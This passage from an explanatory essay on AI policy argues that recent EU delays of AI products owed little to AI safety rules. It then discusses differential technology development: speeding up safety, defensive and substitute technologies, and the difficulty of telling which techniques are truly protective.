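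Apple held back Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, saying that the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, might force it to open its systems in ways that weakened privacy and security. That law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and EU customers could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac in October 2024. If rules about the AI itself had been the obstacle, Apple would have had to hold it back on both devices.

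The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after all four products were available. The Act therefore can't have directly required these delays, though companies may have prepared for it earlier. On this evidence, AI safety rules account for little or none of the delay in these four cases.

Companies' explanations also call for some caution, because Apple and Meta opposed the laws they blamed, and withholding products gave them an argument against those laws. Regulators could say that a company would have launched sooner if it had answered their questions sooner. The European cases don't show that safety rules are harmless. The US government withdrew Fable and Mythos over security, and a law that required approval before release could also cause delays.

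### Building protection first

Governments can also improve safety without restricting any AI product, by speeding up technologies that protect people. Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it:

- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as better tests and monitoring do for AI.
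- **Defensive technologies** protect people from it, as vaccines protect them from an engineered virus.
- **Substitutes** provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The order of invention matters because a dangerous technology does less harm if the protection already exists. A model that can design viruses would be less dangerous if the world could produce a new vaccine within weeks. But delaying that model by a year would achieve little if nobody used the year to build vaccine factories.

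It can be hard to tell whether a technology is protective. The training method that Ouyang and colleagues tested made GPT-3 better at following instructions and less likely to produce toxic text. It also made language models much easier to sell, and OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew more money and competitors into AI. A safety technique that doesn't make a model less useful, or even makes it more useful, is attractive to developers but may also speed up the development of more dangerous models.

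The same difficulty appears in biology, where research on how a virus escapes immunity can help people improve vaccines or defeat them. Even a filter that makes open models safer could encourage developers to publish more capable models than they otherwise would.

Some projects are easier to classify because they give an attacker almost nothing. Hospitals can install better air filtration, governments can pay volunteers to review and patch important software, and companies can deliver security updates faster. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI. They reduce the harm that any release can do, so developers could safely allow wider access to their existing models.
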